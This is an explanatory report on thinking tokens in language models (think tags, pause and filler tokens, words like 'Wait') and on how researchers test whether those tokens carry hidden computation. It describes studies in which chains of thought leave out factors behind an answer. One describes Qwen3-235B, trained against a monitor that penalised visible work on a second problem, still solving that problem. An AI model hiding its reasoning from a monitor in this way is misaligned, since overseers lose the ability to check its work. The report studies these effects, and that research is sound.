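# Thinking tokens in language models and whether they carry computation

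## What is a thinking token, and what would it mean for one to carry computation?

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Since about 2022, developers have improved those answers by letting the model write out intermediate steps first, a practice called chain of thought (CoT). *Thinking token* is an umbrella term for the tokens that mark off this reasoning or make room for it: tags at its start and end, special pause symbols, rows of dots, and words such as "Wait".

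A row of dots means nothing to a reader. Yet some models answer certain questions more accurately with dots in front of the answer than without them. Perhaps the network does part of the calculation at the positions of the dots, keeps the results there and uses them when it answers. Or perhaps the dots merely shift the model into a different way of responding, and nothing about the problem sits there at all. One prompt is enough to show the difference. It comes from a set of test questions in Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*:

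> What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon? . . . . . . . . . . Answer:

Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6, so the right answer is 80. The prompt gives neither number, so the model has to recall both and add them. If it must answer immediately, it can't write them down first.

The question matters because people judge models largely by what the models write. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that the most common methods for making a model behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by rating or comparing its output tokens. Even written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, collect studies in which the text left out factors that had affected the answer. Dots reveal even less, because a reader sees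 the same ten dots whether the model used them to add 74 and 6, used them for something else or didn't use them at all. To investigate further, a reader would need access to the model's activations (the numbers that the network computes at each position).

### Four kinds of thinking token

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. **Think tags** mark where this reasoning begins and ends. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to use them. The prompt asked for the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside a second pair of tags. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and the right format with equal weight.

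**Pause tokens** are blank symbols that developers add to a model's vocabulary during training. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with such a token and appended ten or fifty copies of it to each question. They ignored the model's predictions at those positions and began reading its answer after the last pause. Training adjusts the token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network, along with the model's other parameters. In the larger model, the embedding adds 1,024 parameters to a billion, far too few to hold much knowledge. The model might have confused a dot used as a pause with a dot in ordinary text, so they used a new token even though a dot would have been simpler.

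**Filler tokens** are ordinary tokens that are irrelevant to the problem, and the model gets no special training for them. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 types, including counting numbers, digits of pi and lists of animals. They treat these tokens as irrelevant because the same fixed sequence appears with every question, so it cannot provide information about any particular answer. This report uses *blank token* for both pause and filler tokens when the difference does not matter.

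**Discourse markers** are words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "So" that a model writes where its reasoning shifts. In a well-known passage from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through its algebra, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back over the equation from the beginning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering.

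| Kind | Who or what supplies it | Sample on the tungsten question |
|---|---|---|
| Think tags | The model, or the template that formats the chat | The question, an opening tag, "Tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, together 80", a closing tag, "80" |
| Pause tokens | The developer, in training and again in use | The question, ten copies of the pause token, "80" |
| Filler tokens | Usually the experimenter, in the prompt | The question, ten dots, "Answer:", "80" |
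| Discourse markers | The model, as it reasons | "Tungsten is 76. Wait, 76 is osmium. Tungsten is 74, so the sum is 80." |

(A warning about names. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, use "thinking tokens" for words like "Hmm" and "Therefore" only. Herel and Mikolov, whose work Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, summarise, used the same phrase for blank tokens in a recurrent network, an older type of model. Two papers on "thinking tokens" can therefore have almost no subject in common.)

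### What a transformer does at each position

All the models above except the recurrent network are transformers. A transformer gives each token a position and represents each position by a vector. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every position. DeepSeek V3, one of the two models that Brauer and colleagues examined in depth, has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. The model chooses the next token using the last layer's vector at the last position.

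Inside a layer two things happen. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Goyal and colleagues write the step for position $k$ like this, with $v_k$ for the vector that enters the layer and $v'_k$ for the one that leaves it:

$$a_k = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(v_{1:k}, v_{1:k}, v_k) + v_k\big)$$

$$v'_k = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{FF}(a_k) + a_k\big)$$

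LN normalises the numbers to keep them in a workable range. Some models apply it before each operation instead of after. Two details in these lines are important for dots.

Attention and the feedforward network each add something to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If layer 15 adds a component that stands for 74 at some position, that component can remain there for layer 40 to use, along with whatever the layers in between have added.

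The subscript $1{:}k$ means that attention at position $k$ covers only positions 1 to $k$. This restriction is called the causal mask. Because of it, dots placed before the question could hold no information about tungsten, since the word has not yet occurred. Each position has a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which is the information other positions can receive from it. Attention compares the current position's query with the keys at positions 1 to $k$ and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

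A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Later positions can access earlier ones only through this cache. If a dot helps to produce the answer "80", it must do so through the keys and values at its position.

Adding ten dots to the question gives the model ten more positions, and each one gets its own pass through all the layers. In DeepSeek V3 that comes to about 610 additional vectors. The number of position pairs in attention also grows. The causal mask leaves $T(T+1)/2$ pairs for $T$ tokens, so adding ten dots to a 20-token prompt raises the number from 210 to 465. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, a model that has seen $K$ tokens normally works with $K$ vectors per layer before it picks the next token, and $M$ blank tokens raise that to $K + M$.

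Extra room for computation doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Goyal and colleagues considered beforehand that the model might skip the pauses, or that the uninformative vectors might drown out the useful ones and make the answers worse.

Dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, which limits the problems they can help with. Information moves to later positions and higher layers, never to lower ones, so a value that forms at a dot in layer 20 is available to later positions only from layer 21 onward. If the model instead writes "74" as a token, that token enters again at the bottom layer, and the model can use all its layers to work with it.

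Levy and colleagues compare written reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard when the solver's memory resets every ten seconds and they can add only one word in each interval. Anything the solver wants to keep must go on the board. The tokens of a chain of thought play the part of the board, and Levy and colleagues stress that the model could recompute everything in the KV cache from the tokens. A solver who may write only dots can't record anything about tungsten on the board. The vectors at the dots' positions can still contain the result of work on the question, because they depend on the question as well as on the dots. These vectors add no information in the strict sense, but they can save a later position from having to derive tungsten's atomic number, 74, again.

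### Where 74, 6 and 80 could sit

The causal mask narrows down the possibilities for the running example.

- **74** could form as early as the word "tungsten", because the prompt has by then mentioned the atomic number and the element. It could also form at any later position, including any dot.
- **6** cannot form as carbon's atomic number before the word "carbon". From there on, any position will do.
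- **80** needs both numbers, so it cannot appear as their sum before "carbon" either. If the layers add the two recalled values, it must also appear higher in the stack than they do. It could form at a dot or at the final position, the end of "Answer:", from which the model predicts its first answer token.

The model could still reach the correct answer in several ways. The final position might draw directly on "tungsten" and "carbon" and do the sum itself, without using the dots. An early dot might hold 74 and a later one 6, with the final position adding them. Or the last dots might do the addition, leaving the final position only to copy 80. The printed output is the same in every case. Brauer and colleagues report that, on questions of this type in DeepSeek V3, they could read the first number most clearly at the first few filler positions, the second number further along, and the sum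 in the last layers just before the answer position. This pattern is consistent with the dots contributing to the computation.

### How the tokens get into the prompt

To find out what ten dots do, an experimenter has to stop the model from doing anything else. Otherwise, a modern model would probably write "Tungsten has atomic number 74" and continue from there. Two techniques prevent this.

*Prefilling* means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. The model then continues from that text as if it had produced the words itself. Baherwani and colleagues prefill the filler and then the word "Answer:", so the model has little left to write except a number. Prefilling can also turn off reasoning in a reasoning model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes this in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with a thinking and a non-thinking mode. In non-thinking mode,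 the chat template prefills an empty pair of think tags, and the model, which was trained on this pattern, responds directly. Brauer and colleagues also used an empty think block to turn off reasoning when they tested filler on Kimi K2.5, another reasoning model.

Baherwani and colleagues could not use prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 because the providers don't allow it, so these models had to write their own filler. They warn that selection effects may bias the results for these models. The cases in which a model complies with the request to write filler may differ from those in which it does not.

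*Few-shot examples* are solved problems that precede the real one and show the model the expected format. A typical prompt from Brauer and colleagues begins with an instruction to reply with just the number and a statement that there will be ten filler tokens. Five examples follow, each with a row of dots. One asks for Søren Kierkegaard's age at death plus 96 and gives the answer 138. The real question comes after the examples. Here the dots are in the user's message, whereas Baherwani and colleagues put them in the model's reply. In both cases the dots come between the question and the answer, so the causal mask lets the model use information from the question when it processes them.

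A fair comparison needs a baseline with the same examples and the same question but no filler anywhere, and Baherwani and colleagues run one. Researchers call the answer in this condition a no-CoT answer, and the filler uplift is the rise in accuracy when filler is present. Even with this baseline, a model given five examples of dots followed by a correct number may learn something about how to respond, which could raise its accuracy without any calculation at the dots.

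### Three meanings of "carries computation"

Claims that a thinking token "does something" run together at least three ideas. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

**The cue claim is that the token changes what the model does next.** Researchers can easily test this by running the model with and without the token, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the outputs. The empty think block in Qwen3 clearly passes this test. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the training data for non-thinking mode included an empty block before the response. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the two modes and found that their prompts differ only in that block and some blank space after it. These few tokens suppress an entire chain of thought, but they are identical for every question, and their effect gives no reason to think that their positions hold any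 information about tungsten.

A training experiment by Baherwani and colleagues isolates a cue even more clearly. They gave Qwen3-235B two school mathematics problems at once and rewarded it for getting the second right, while a monitor penalised any work on the second problem inside the reasoning for the first. The trained model reached 96.5% accuracy on the second problem, which fell to 94.4% when they deleted the reasoning for the first. Putting a single random token in the gap restored accuracy completely, so the model needed a token there, but it didn't matter which one.

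The **storage claim** is that the activations at the token hold information specific to the problem. In the running example, this would mean that researchers could recover 74 from the activations at the dots, and 26 when the question names iron instead. The model's output alone cannot establish this, so researchers need a readout, such as the logit lens, which turns a mid-layer activation into token probabilities, or a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The readout also has to change with the problem, because one that returns "some two-digit number" at every dot has only picked up the format of the task.

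Filler tokens can improve accuracy without storing any part of the problem, so a gain in accuracy is no substitute for a readout. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so that those positions could contain nothing about the question. On multiplication problems without few-shot examples, the gain persisted. They suggest that the filler changes how attention spreads over the prompt, or that the shifted positions have an effect. A failed readout is also hard to interpret. As Brauer and colleagues note, the logit lens cannot detect content that does not line up with the model's vocabulary, so it might miss 74 even if the number were present.

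**The dependence claim is that the answer depends on that stored information.** Suppose a probe recovers 74 from the third dot. The final position may still have used the word "tungsten" directly and not that dot. The same weights operate at every position, so a network that has learned to recall facts about a recently mentioned element may do so at a dot even when this has no effect on the answer. Baherwani and colleagues make the same point about their own probing result, cautioning that the model may not use what a probe can decode. The 74 may also come from the probe itself. If the dot holds only the identity of the element, a probe trained on enough examples could learn to convert "tungsten" into 74, a step the model never took at that position.

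Determining whether the dots carry computation requires an intervention. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures the change in the output. For example, the experimenter could copy the vectors at the ten dots from a run on "iron plus carbon" into the run on "tungsten plus carbon", leaving the question unchanged. If the model now answers 32, which is iron's 26 plus carbon's 6, then the answer depends on what the dots contain. If it answers 51 or produces nonsense, the patch has damaged something the model needs. This is weaker evidence, because a crude enough disturbance will break almost any calculation. If it still answers 80, the model may not have been using the dots, or it may have another way to compute the answer that compensates for the change.

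A model's answer can also depend on the dots without the dots improving its accuracy. Brauer and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 gets about 21% of these two-element sums right with no filler. If the tungsten question is one of those, the model could run its calculation through the dots when they are present and still answer correctly when they are absent. The iron transplant would then change the answer to 32, while removing the dots instead would leave it at 80.

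## What do the opening and closing think tags do in a reasoning model?

Think tags get their effect from the model's training text, since a transformer has no special machinery for them. A typical training example contains a question, the opening tag, hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, the closing tag and the answer, in that order. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so after enough examples it is likely to continue an opening tag with long reasoning and a closing tag with a finished answer.

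A method by Zelikman and colleagues, as described by Jang and colleagues, puts start-of-thought and end-of-thought tokens at every step of generation, rather than around one long block per question. Between these tokens, the model writes several rationales for the text that follows, which improves its predictions of that text.

In the usual format, the reasoning also tends to start with the same words, commonly "Okay" or "Alright" in DeepSeek's models and Qwen3 (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Mid-Think*). Developers pass this pattern on when they fine-tune new models on reasoning that older models wrote. One dataset of such reasoning, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains both the tags and the "Okay".

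### The empty think block

A hybrid model can either reason first or answer immediately. Qwen3 answers immediately after an empty think block and a blank line, a pattern in its training data. Inserting an empty think block also works on models trained only to reason first. Yang and colleagues tried it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 68.2% and its average output fell from 3,957 tokens to 718. The method probably works because an answer follows the closing tag in every training example, so the model writes an answer after the tag even without training on empty blocks.

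A model given an empty think block can still do a good deal of working in its visible response. With an empty block, Qwen3-8B writes about 1,013 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 4,520 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). An experimenter who wants an answer without any chain of thought (CoT) also has to forbid working in the visible response, as Brauer and colleagues did with Kimi K2.5.

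Further training can also teach a model to do its long reasoning after the closing tag. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning while keeping the empty think block in place. Its AIME accuracy in this mode rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, and its responses grew from 4,520 tokens to 13,591.

Even without such training, an early closing tag doesn't reliably end the reasoning. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason in full on MATH500, kept only the first tenth of the reasoning and had the model write its response from there. The full outputs averaged 5,557 tokens, so the tenth they kept can't have been much more than 550. The shortened outputs still averaged 2,145 tokens, which leaves almost 1,600 written after the cut. The model writes only 1,013 after an empty block, so it was probably finishing some of its reasoning in the response.

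In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubled the closing tag's logit, the score that determines how likely the model is to write the tag. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to 56%. The change made little difference in the other four models they tested.

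### "Okay" as the switch

Yang and colleagues suspected that the tags matter less than the tokens next to them. They first measured how much attention Qwen3-8B's generated tokens give to each token at the start of the reply, averaged over all layers and heads. In think mode, attention was concentrated on "Okay", which received 3.18 times the average for the other prompt tokens. In no-think mode, it was concentrated on the newlines after the closing tag, at 5.27 times the average.

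They then started the model's reply in five different ways and scored the results on MATH500, AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Start of the reply | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening think tag, then "Okay" (think mode) | 94.6 | 71.6 | 60.9 |
| Empty think block (no-think mode) | 83.2 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| "Okay" with no think tag | 94.1 | 72.7 | 59.3 |
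| A made-up "reason" tag, then "Okay" | 94.0 | 72.7 | 56.6 |
| Empty think block, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 |

Removing the opening tag made almost no difference as long as "Okay" was there. A made-up tag worked as well in mathematics but scored about four points lower on GPQA. Adding "Okay" after an empty block undid most of the block's effect on MATH500 and about two thirds of it on AIME. Yang and colleagues made this halfway state into a method and named their paper after it. With the made-up tag and "Okay" placed after an empty block, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on MATH500 using 2,753 tokens per problem, about half as many as in think mode. In this format, the newlines received 3.08 times the average attention and "Okay" received 2.10 times.

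The best evidence that the model learns this cue from its training text comes from DASD-4B-Thinking, a model whose reasoning starts with "We need". In this model, attention concentrated on "We". Placing "We" after an empty block raised its MATH500 score from 82.4% to 88.8%, close to the 90.8% it reaches in think mode. Adding "We" didn't help Qwen3-8B, which scored 82.2% with it and 83.2% with the empty block alone. The word means the same thing in both cases, but only DASD-4B-Thinking was trained on thousands of chains of reasoning that start with it.

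The opening tag is therefore a replaceable part of a learned cue. Its effect on its own is less clear, because none of the five formats puts an unfamiliar first word after an open think tag. Qwen3-8B normally writes "Okay" after the tag, so the tag may act mainly by making that word likely. Forcing the model to start with "We" inside an open block would help settle this.

This evidence doesn't establish what the activations at "Okay" or the tags contain. An attention weight only scales the value at a position, so a large weight on a value close to zero adds almost nothing. Some tokens, called attention sinks, also attract heavy attention in many contexts regardless of their content. Averaging over every head could also hide a single head that reads something specific from the tag. The scores in the table measure behaviour, so they support the cue claim but don't settle the questions of storage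 and dependence.

### Looking inside the two modes

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, compared the modes from the inside, using sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person can recognise, which single numbers in the original vector rarely do. For an activation $x$, the version they used computes

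$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Cheng and colleagues took $x$ from the residual stream at layer 13, used a dictionary of 65,536 features and lowered $K$ from 200 to 20 during training.

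In thinking mode, the strongest feature was 4416, which activated on trial calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see". In no-thinking mode, it was 10770, which activated mostly on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Cheng and colleagues describe thinking mode as sparse and intense, with a few features activating strongly, and no-thinking mode as more diffuse. The twenty most active features in each mode had an average activation of about 9.0 in thinking mode and 11.7 in no-thinking mode, with peaks of about 75 and 60. On easy problems, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations in thinking mode, while feature 10770 accounted for 37 in no-thinking mode. On the hardest problems, a single feature accounted for all 100 in both modes.

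They also suppressed the three most active thinking features, one at a time, while the model wrote inside the think block. Suppressing feature 28634 made the output up to 454% longer and more repetitive, with more words like "wait" and "maybe", and the model no longer put its final answer in the required box. Suppressing feature 4416 also lengthened the output but made those words rarer.

We can learn little about the tags from these results. The model writes different text in the two modes, with more words of reasoning in one and more formulas in the other, so different features would respond even if the tags had no lasting effect on the network. Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, on 108 million tokens for thinking and 65 million for no-thinking, with different batch sizes. These training differences could explain part of the gap between 9.0 and 11.7.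 A better comparison would give the model identical text after an open tag and after an empty block, and analyze both runs with the same autoencoder. The suppression experiment shows that the features affect the writing, but it suppresses them at the tokens inside the block, not at the tag itself.

### Does the tag's position hold anything about the problem?

The opening think tag could carry computation. It comes after the question, so the causal mask lets its position attend to the whole question. When the template supplies the tag, this is also the last position the model processes before it starts generating text.

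Sheng and colleagues tested whether a model's activations at the opening tag predict how long its reasoning will be. They recorded these activations in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, and used a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens. On test problems, the predictions correlated with the true lengths at more than 0.8, and later layers gave better predictions than early ones.

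They also looked for a direction that stands for difficulty. For each layer $l$ they took the mean activation at the tag over problems of level $i$ and subtracted the mean for level 1:

$$r^{(l)}_{i \leftarrow 1} = \bar{h}^{(l)}_{i} - \bar{h}^{(l)}_{1}, \qquad i = 2, \ldots, 5$$

The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 in the best layer, and they were longer for harder problems. So the activations at the tag differ between easy and hard problems mainly along one direction, and the distance along it correlates with how much the model will write.

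This technically satisfies the storage claim, since difficulty is a fact about the particular problem, but a very coarse one. "Tungsten plus carbon" and "iron plus carbon" would probably get nearly the same predicted length, and nobody could recover 74 or 26 from that length. The information may also not be specific to the tag. Sheng and colleagues probed only the last position of the prompt, so the end of the question might hold the same estimate.

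A probe could also be picking up little more than the wording of the question. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested for this on a related task in *Knowing Before Saying*. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which don't use think tags, and trained a small neural network as a probe to predict from the last prompt token whether a chain of thought would end in the right answer. On data balanced so that guessing would score 50%, the probe scored between 60% and 76.4%, depending on the model and the dataset. For comparison, BERT, an older language model that classifies text well, scored between 53.5% and 69.1% when trained on the prompt alone.

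| Model and dataset | Probe on activations (%) | BERT on the text (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 53.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 60.1 | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 65.5 | 1.6 |

Much of the probe's above-chance performance could thus be matched using the text alone. The probe scored higher than BERT in all six cases, but each test set had about 1,000 questions, so the smallest differences could be noise. Afzal and colleagues also trained a probe on every layer, which gave the probes more chances than BERT to score well by luck.

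Other evidence suggests that the activations hold more than a general impression of difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the first output token and used them to predict success on mathematics and programming tasks. The probes recovered a measure of difficulty that was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgments. A model's own chances of success are harder to guess from a problem's wording than the difficulty a teacher would assign.

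Sheng and colleagues then tested whether their direction affects behaviour. They averaged the four vectors into one, $r^{(l)}$, and added a multiple $\lambda r^{(l)}$ to the activations while the model ran. With $\lambda = -0.2$, a 32-billion-parameter model's output on GPQA fell from 5,881 tokens to 266, and its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it wrote 6,810 tokens and scored 59.8%. Adding the vector shortened a 14-billion-parameter model's output, however, from 6,366 tokens to 5,137 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Subtracting the vector also made the closing tag more likely, which fits the shorter reasoning.

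So the direction matters somewhere in the network. But Sheng and colleagues added the vector at every layer and every position, including all the reasoning tokens, so the experiment can't show that the direction matters at the tag. Later positions could ignore the estimate at the tag, and the point where the model stops could depend instead on the reasoning it has written so far.

### Swapping the tag between problems

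An experimenter could test whether later tokens depend on what the tag holds by moving its activations from one problem to another, but no published work appears to have done this. The nearest experiments move activations from written reasoning into a direct answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers ran a model on the same question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They copied the activation at a single reasoning token into the last prompt position of the direct run, which was sometimes enough to produce the right answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), applied the same procedure to every reasoning token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

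Because both runs use the same question, a successful patch could mean either that the activation contains part of the solution or that it pushes the model into a state in which it solves such problems better. Patching between different questions can separate these explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes such a comparison for attention heads, on 32 short word problems. Activations from another question still moved the model's output towards what it produces with a chain of thought, but less than activations from the same question did. Part of the effect at those heads therefore seems to be general, and part specific to the problem. It is unknown whether the same is true at a think tag.

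The iron transplant described for the dots would also work on an empty think block. The experimenter runs a reasoning model on the tungsten and iron questions, each followed by the empty block, and asks for just the number. The two element names must have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up; if they don't, the experimenter can use another pair. The experimenter then replaces the KV-cache entries at the block's positions in the tungsten run with those from the iron run. An answer of 32 would show that the model was using an atomic number, or at least the identity of the element, stored at the block. If the answer stays at 80, the block probably serves only as a cue.

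With an open tag, reasoning length is a more promising measure than the answer, which the model can still work out by going back to the question as it reasons. An experimenter could transplant the tag's activation from a level 5 problem into a level 1 problem and count the reasoning tokens. Longer reasoning would show that the difficulty estimate Sheng and colleagues found at the tag affects how long the model reasons. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activation at all. Making the same swap at the last token of the question would show whether the tag has a special role or the model can read the difficulty just as well from that earlier token.

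## Do words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" mark places where the answer is worked out?

A reasoning model might write, "Tungsten is 76. Wait, 76 is osmium. Tungsten is 74, so the sum is 80." The correction begins at "Wait", and the model may work something out at that token. But the work could also happen in the words that follow, with "Wait" only making the model more likely to check what it wrote. Or the model could detect the mistake before it writes "Wait", since it picks that word using the activation at the full stop after "76". "Wait" gets activations of its own only after it has been written and enters the network as a token.

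### Peaks of information about the answer

Qian and colleagues argue that these words mark especially informative moments. They wanted to know how closely a model's activations relate to the correct answer at each step of its reasoning, and they framed this in terms of mutual information. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ with joint density $p(x,y)$, this is

$$I(X;Y) = \int\!\!\int p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

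It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it grows the more one of them narrows down the other. It is hard to compute for vectors of several thousand numbers, so they estimated it with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). This checks whether cases with similar values of $X$ also tend to have similar values of $Y$. The similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is $\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Given $n$ pairs of vectors, with all the similarities among the $X$s in a table $K_X$ and those among the $Y$s in a table $K_Y$, the estimate is

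$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. For $X$ they took the last-layer activation from which the model predicts its next token, and for $Y$ the activation it produces when it reads the correct answer on its own. This gives a score $m_t$ for each step $t$. They call a step a peak if

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where a quarter of the scores lie below $Q_1$ and three quarters below $Q_3$. Statisticians commonly use the same rule to pick out outliers.

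On 100 problems from the MATH training set, peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of the steps in six reasoning models. To find the word each peak corresponded to, Qian and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the activations and took the most probable token. "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let" and "Okay" were common, but so were "The" and, in one model, "we" and "to".

Developers had trained these reasoning models from ordinary models, which had lower average scores and weaker peaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, peaks were on average 3.4 interquartile ranges ($Q_3 - Q_1$) from the median, compared with 4.5 in its reasoning version. The averages were nearly the same for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (2.55) and its reasoning version (2.60).

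### What a peak can mean

Qian and colleagues also connect mutual information to accuracy. If $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the answer $y$, and $h_1, \ldots, h_T$ are the activations, they show that the probability of error $p_e$ satisfies

$$p_e \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j=1}^{T} I(y;\,h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

The limit on the error therefore falls as information about the answer increases. But the proof assumes a guesser that makes the best possible use of the activations, which a real model may not do. The sum also counts only the information each activation adds to the earlier ones, while the measured scores also include information already present in earlier activations.

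More fundamentally, mutual information can't show whether the model has worked out the answer. An activation that encoded only the question would have all the information about the answer, because the question determines it. A probe has the same problem if it reads "tungsten" from an activation and converts it to the atomic number 74 itself.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 0.35% of steps by chance, or 1.8 peaks per problem for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had 2.6. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had almost 25, too many to explain this way. The average number of steps was between 490 and 512 for every model, so Qian and colleagues probably cut the reasoning off at 512 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes almost 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500, so the measured text would have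 included opening words such as "Okay" and "Let" but missed most of the places where it reconsidered.

It is also unclear how the scores were calculated and what they mean. The published formula can't give a value above 1 when similarities are between 0 and 1, yet the average scores for the Qwen models ranged from 1.3 to 4.0, so the actual calculation must have been different. HSIC also needs many pairs of vectors, but Qian and colleagues plot peaks for individual problems, where each step supplies only one pair. If they compared the same step across 100 problems, a peak would mean that the activations vary with the answer. If they treated the coordinates of two vectors as the pairs, a peak might mean only that the vectors have a similar pattern.

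Even a sound measurement would place the information at the token before "Wait", one position too early to support the claim about "Wait" itself. Qian and colleagues also measured activations only from the last layer, and later tokens can't attend to those because no higher layer follows. A lower layer at the same position could hold the same information in a form that later tokens can use, but the study's scores don't cover lower layers.

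### Taking the words away

Qian and colleagues then blocked some of these words by setting their probability to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell, though they show the size of the drop only in a chart. Blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, made little difference. The comparison is weak if they drew those tokens from the whole vocabulary. Most of its 100,000 or more tokens would never appear in a mathematics solution, so blocking a few of them would change nothing. A fairer test would block other words as common as "So" and "Wait".

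Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,023 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They found twice as many discourse markers in wrong answers as in right ones. This could be because hard problems lead to both more hesitation and more mistakes, or because wrong answers are longer. Length is not the whole explanation, since Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, still found a difference when they looked only at the first token of each paragraph. In a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, the average probability of "Wait" in that position was 15.4% in correct responses and 25.8% in incorrect ones.

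Ding and colleagues also made eight expressions less likely, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but". Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures they blamed on excessive reflection or on running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of error presumably became more common. The words may have wasted tokens on some problems and prevented mistakes on others.

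The most extensive test comes from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They compiled a list of 17 words from the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a model by the Qwen team, and blocked every token that contained one of them, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh". The list included "check", "again" and "another" as well as "wait" and "hmm". These are their results on AIME problems:

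| Model and exam | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, words blocked (%) | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B, 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 15,161 | 11,185 |
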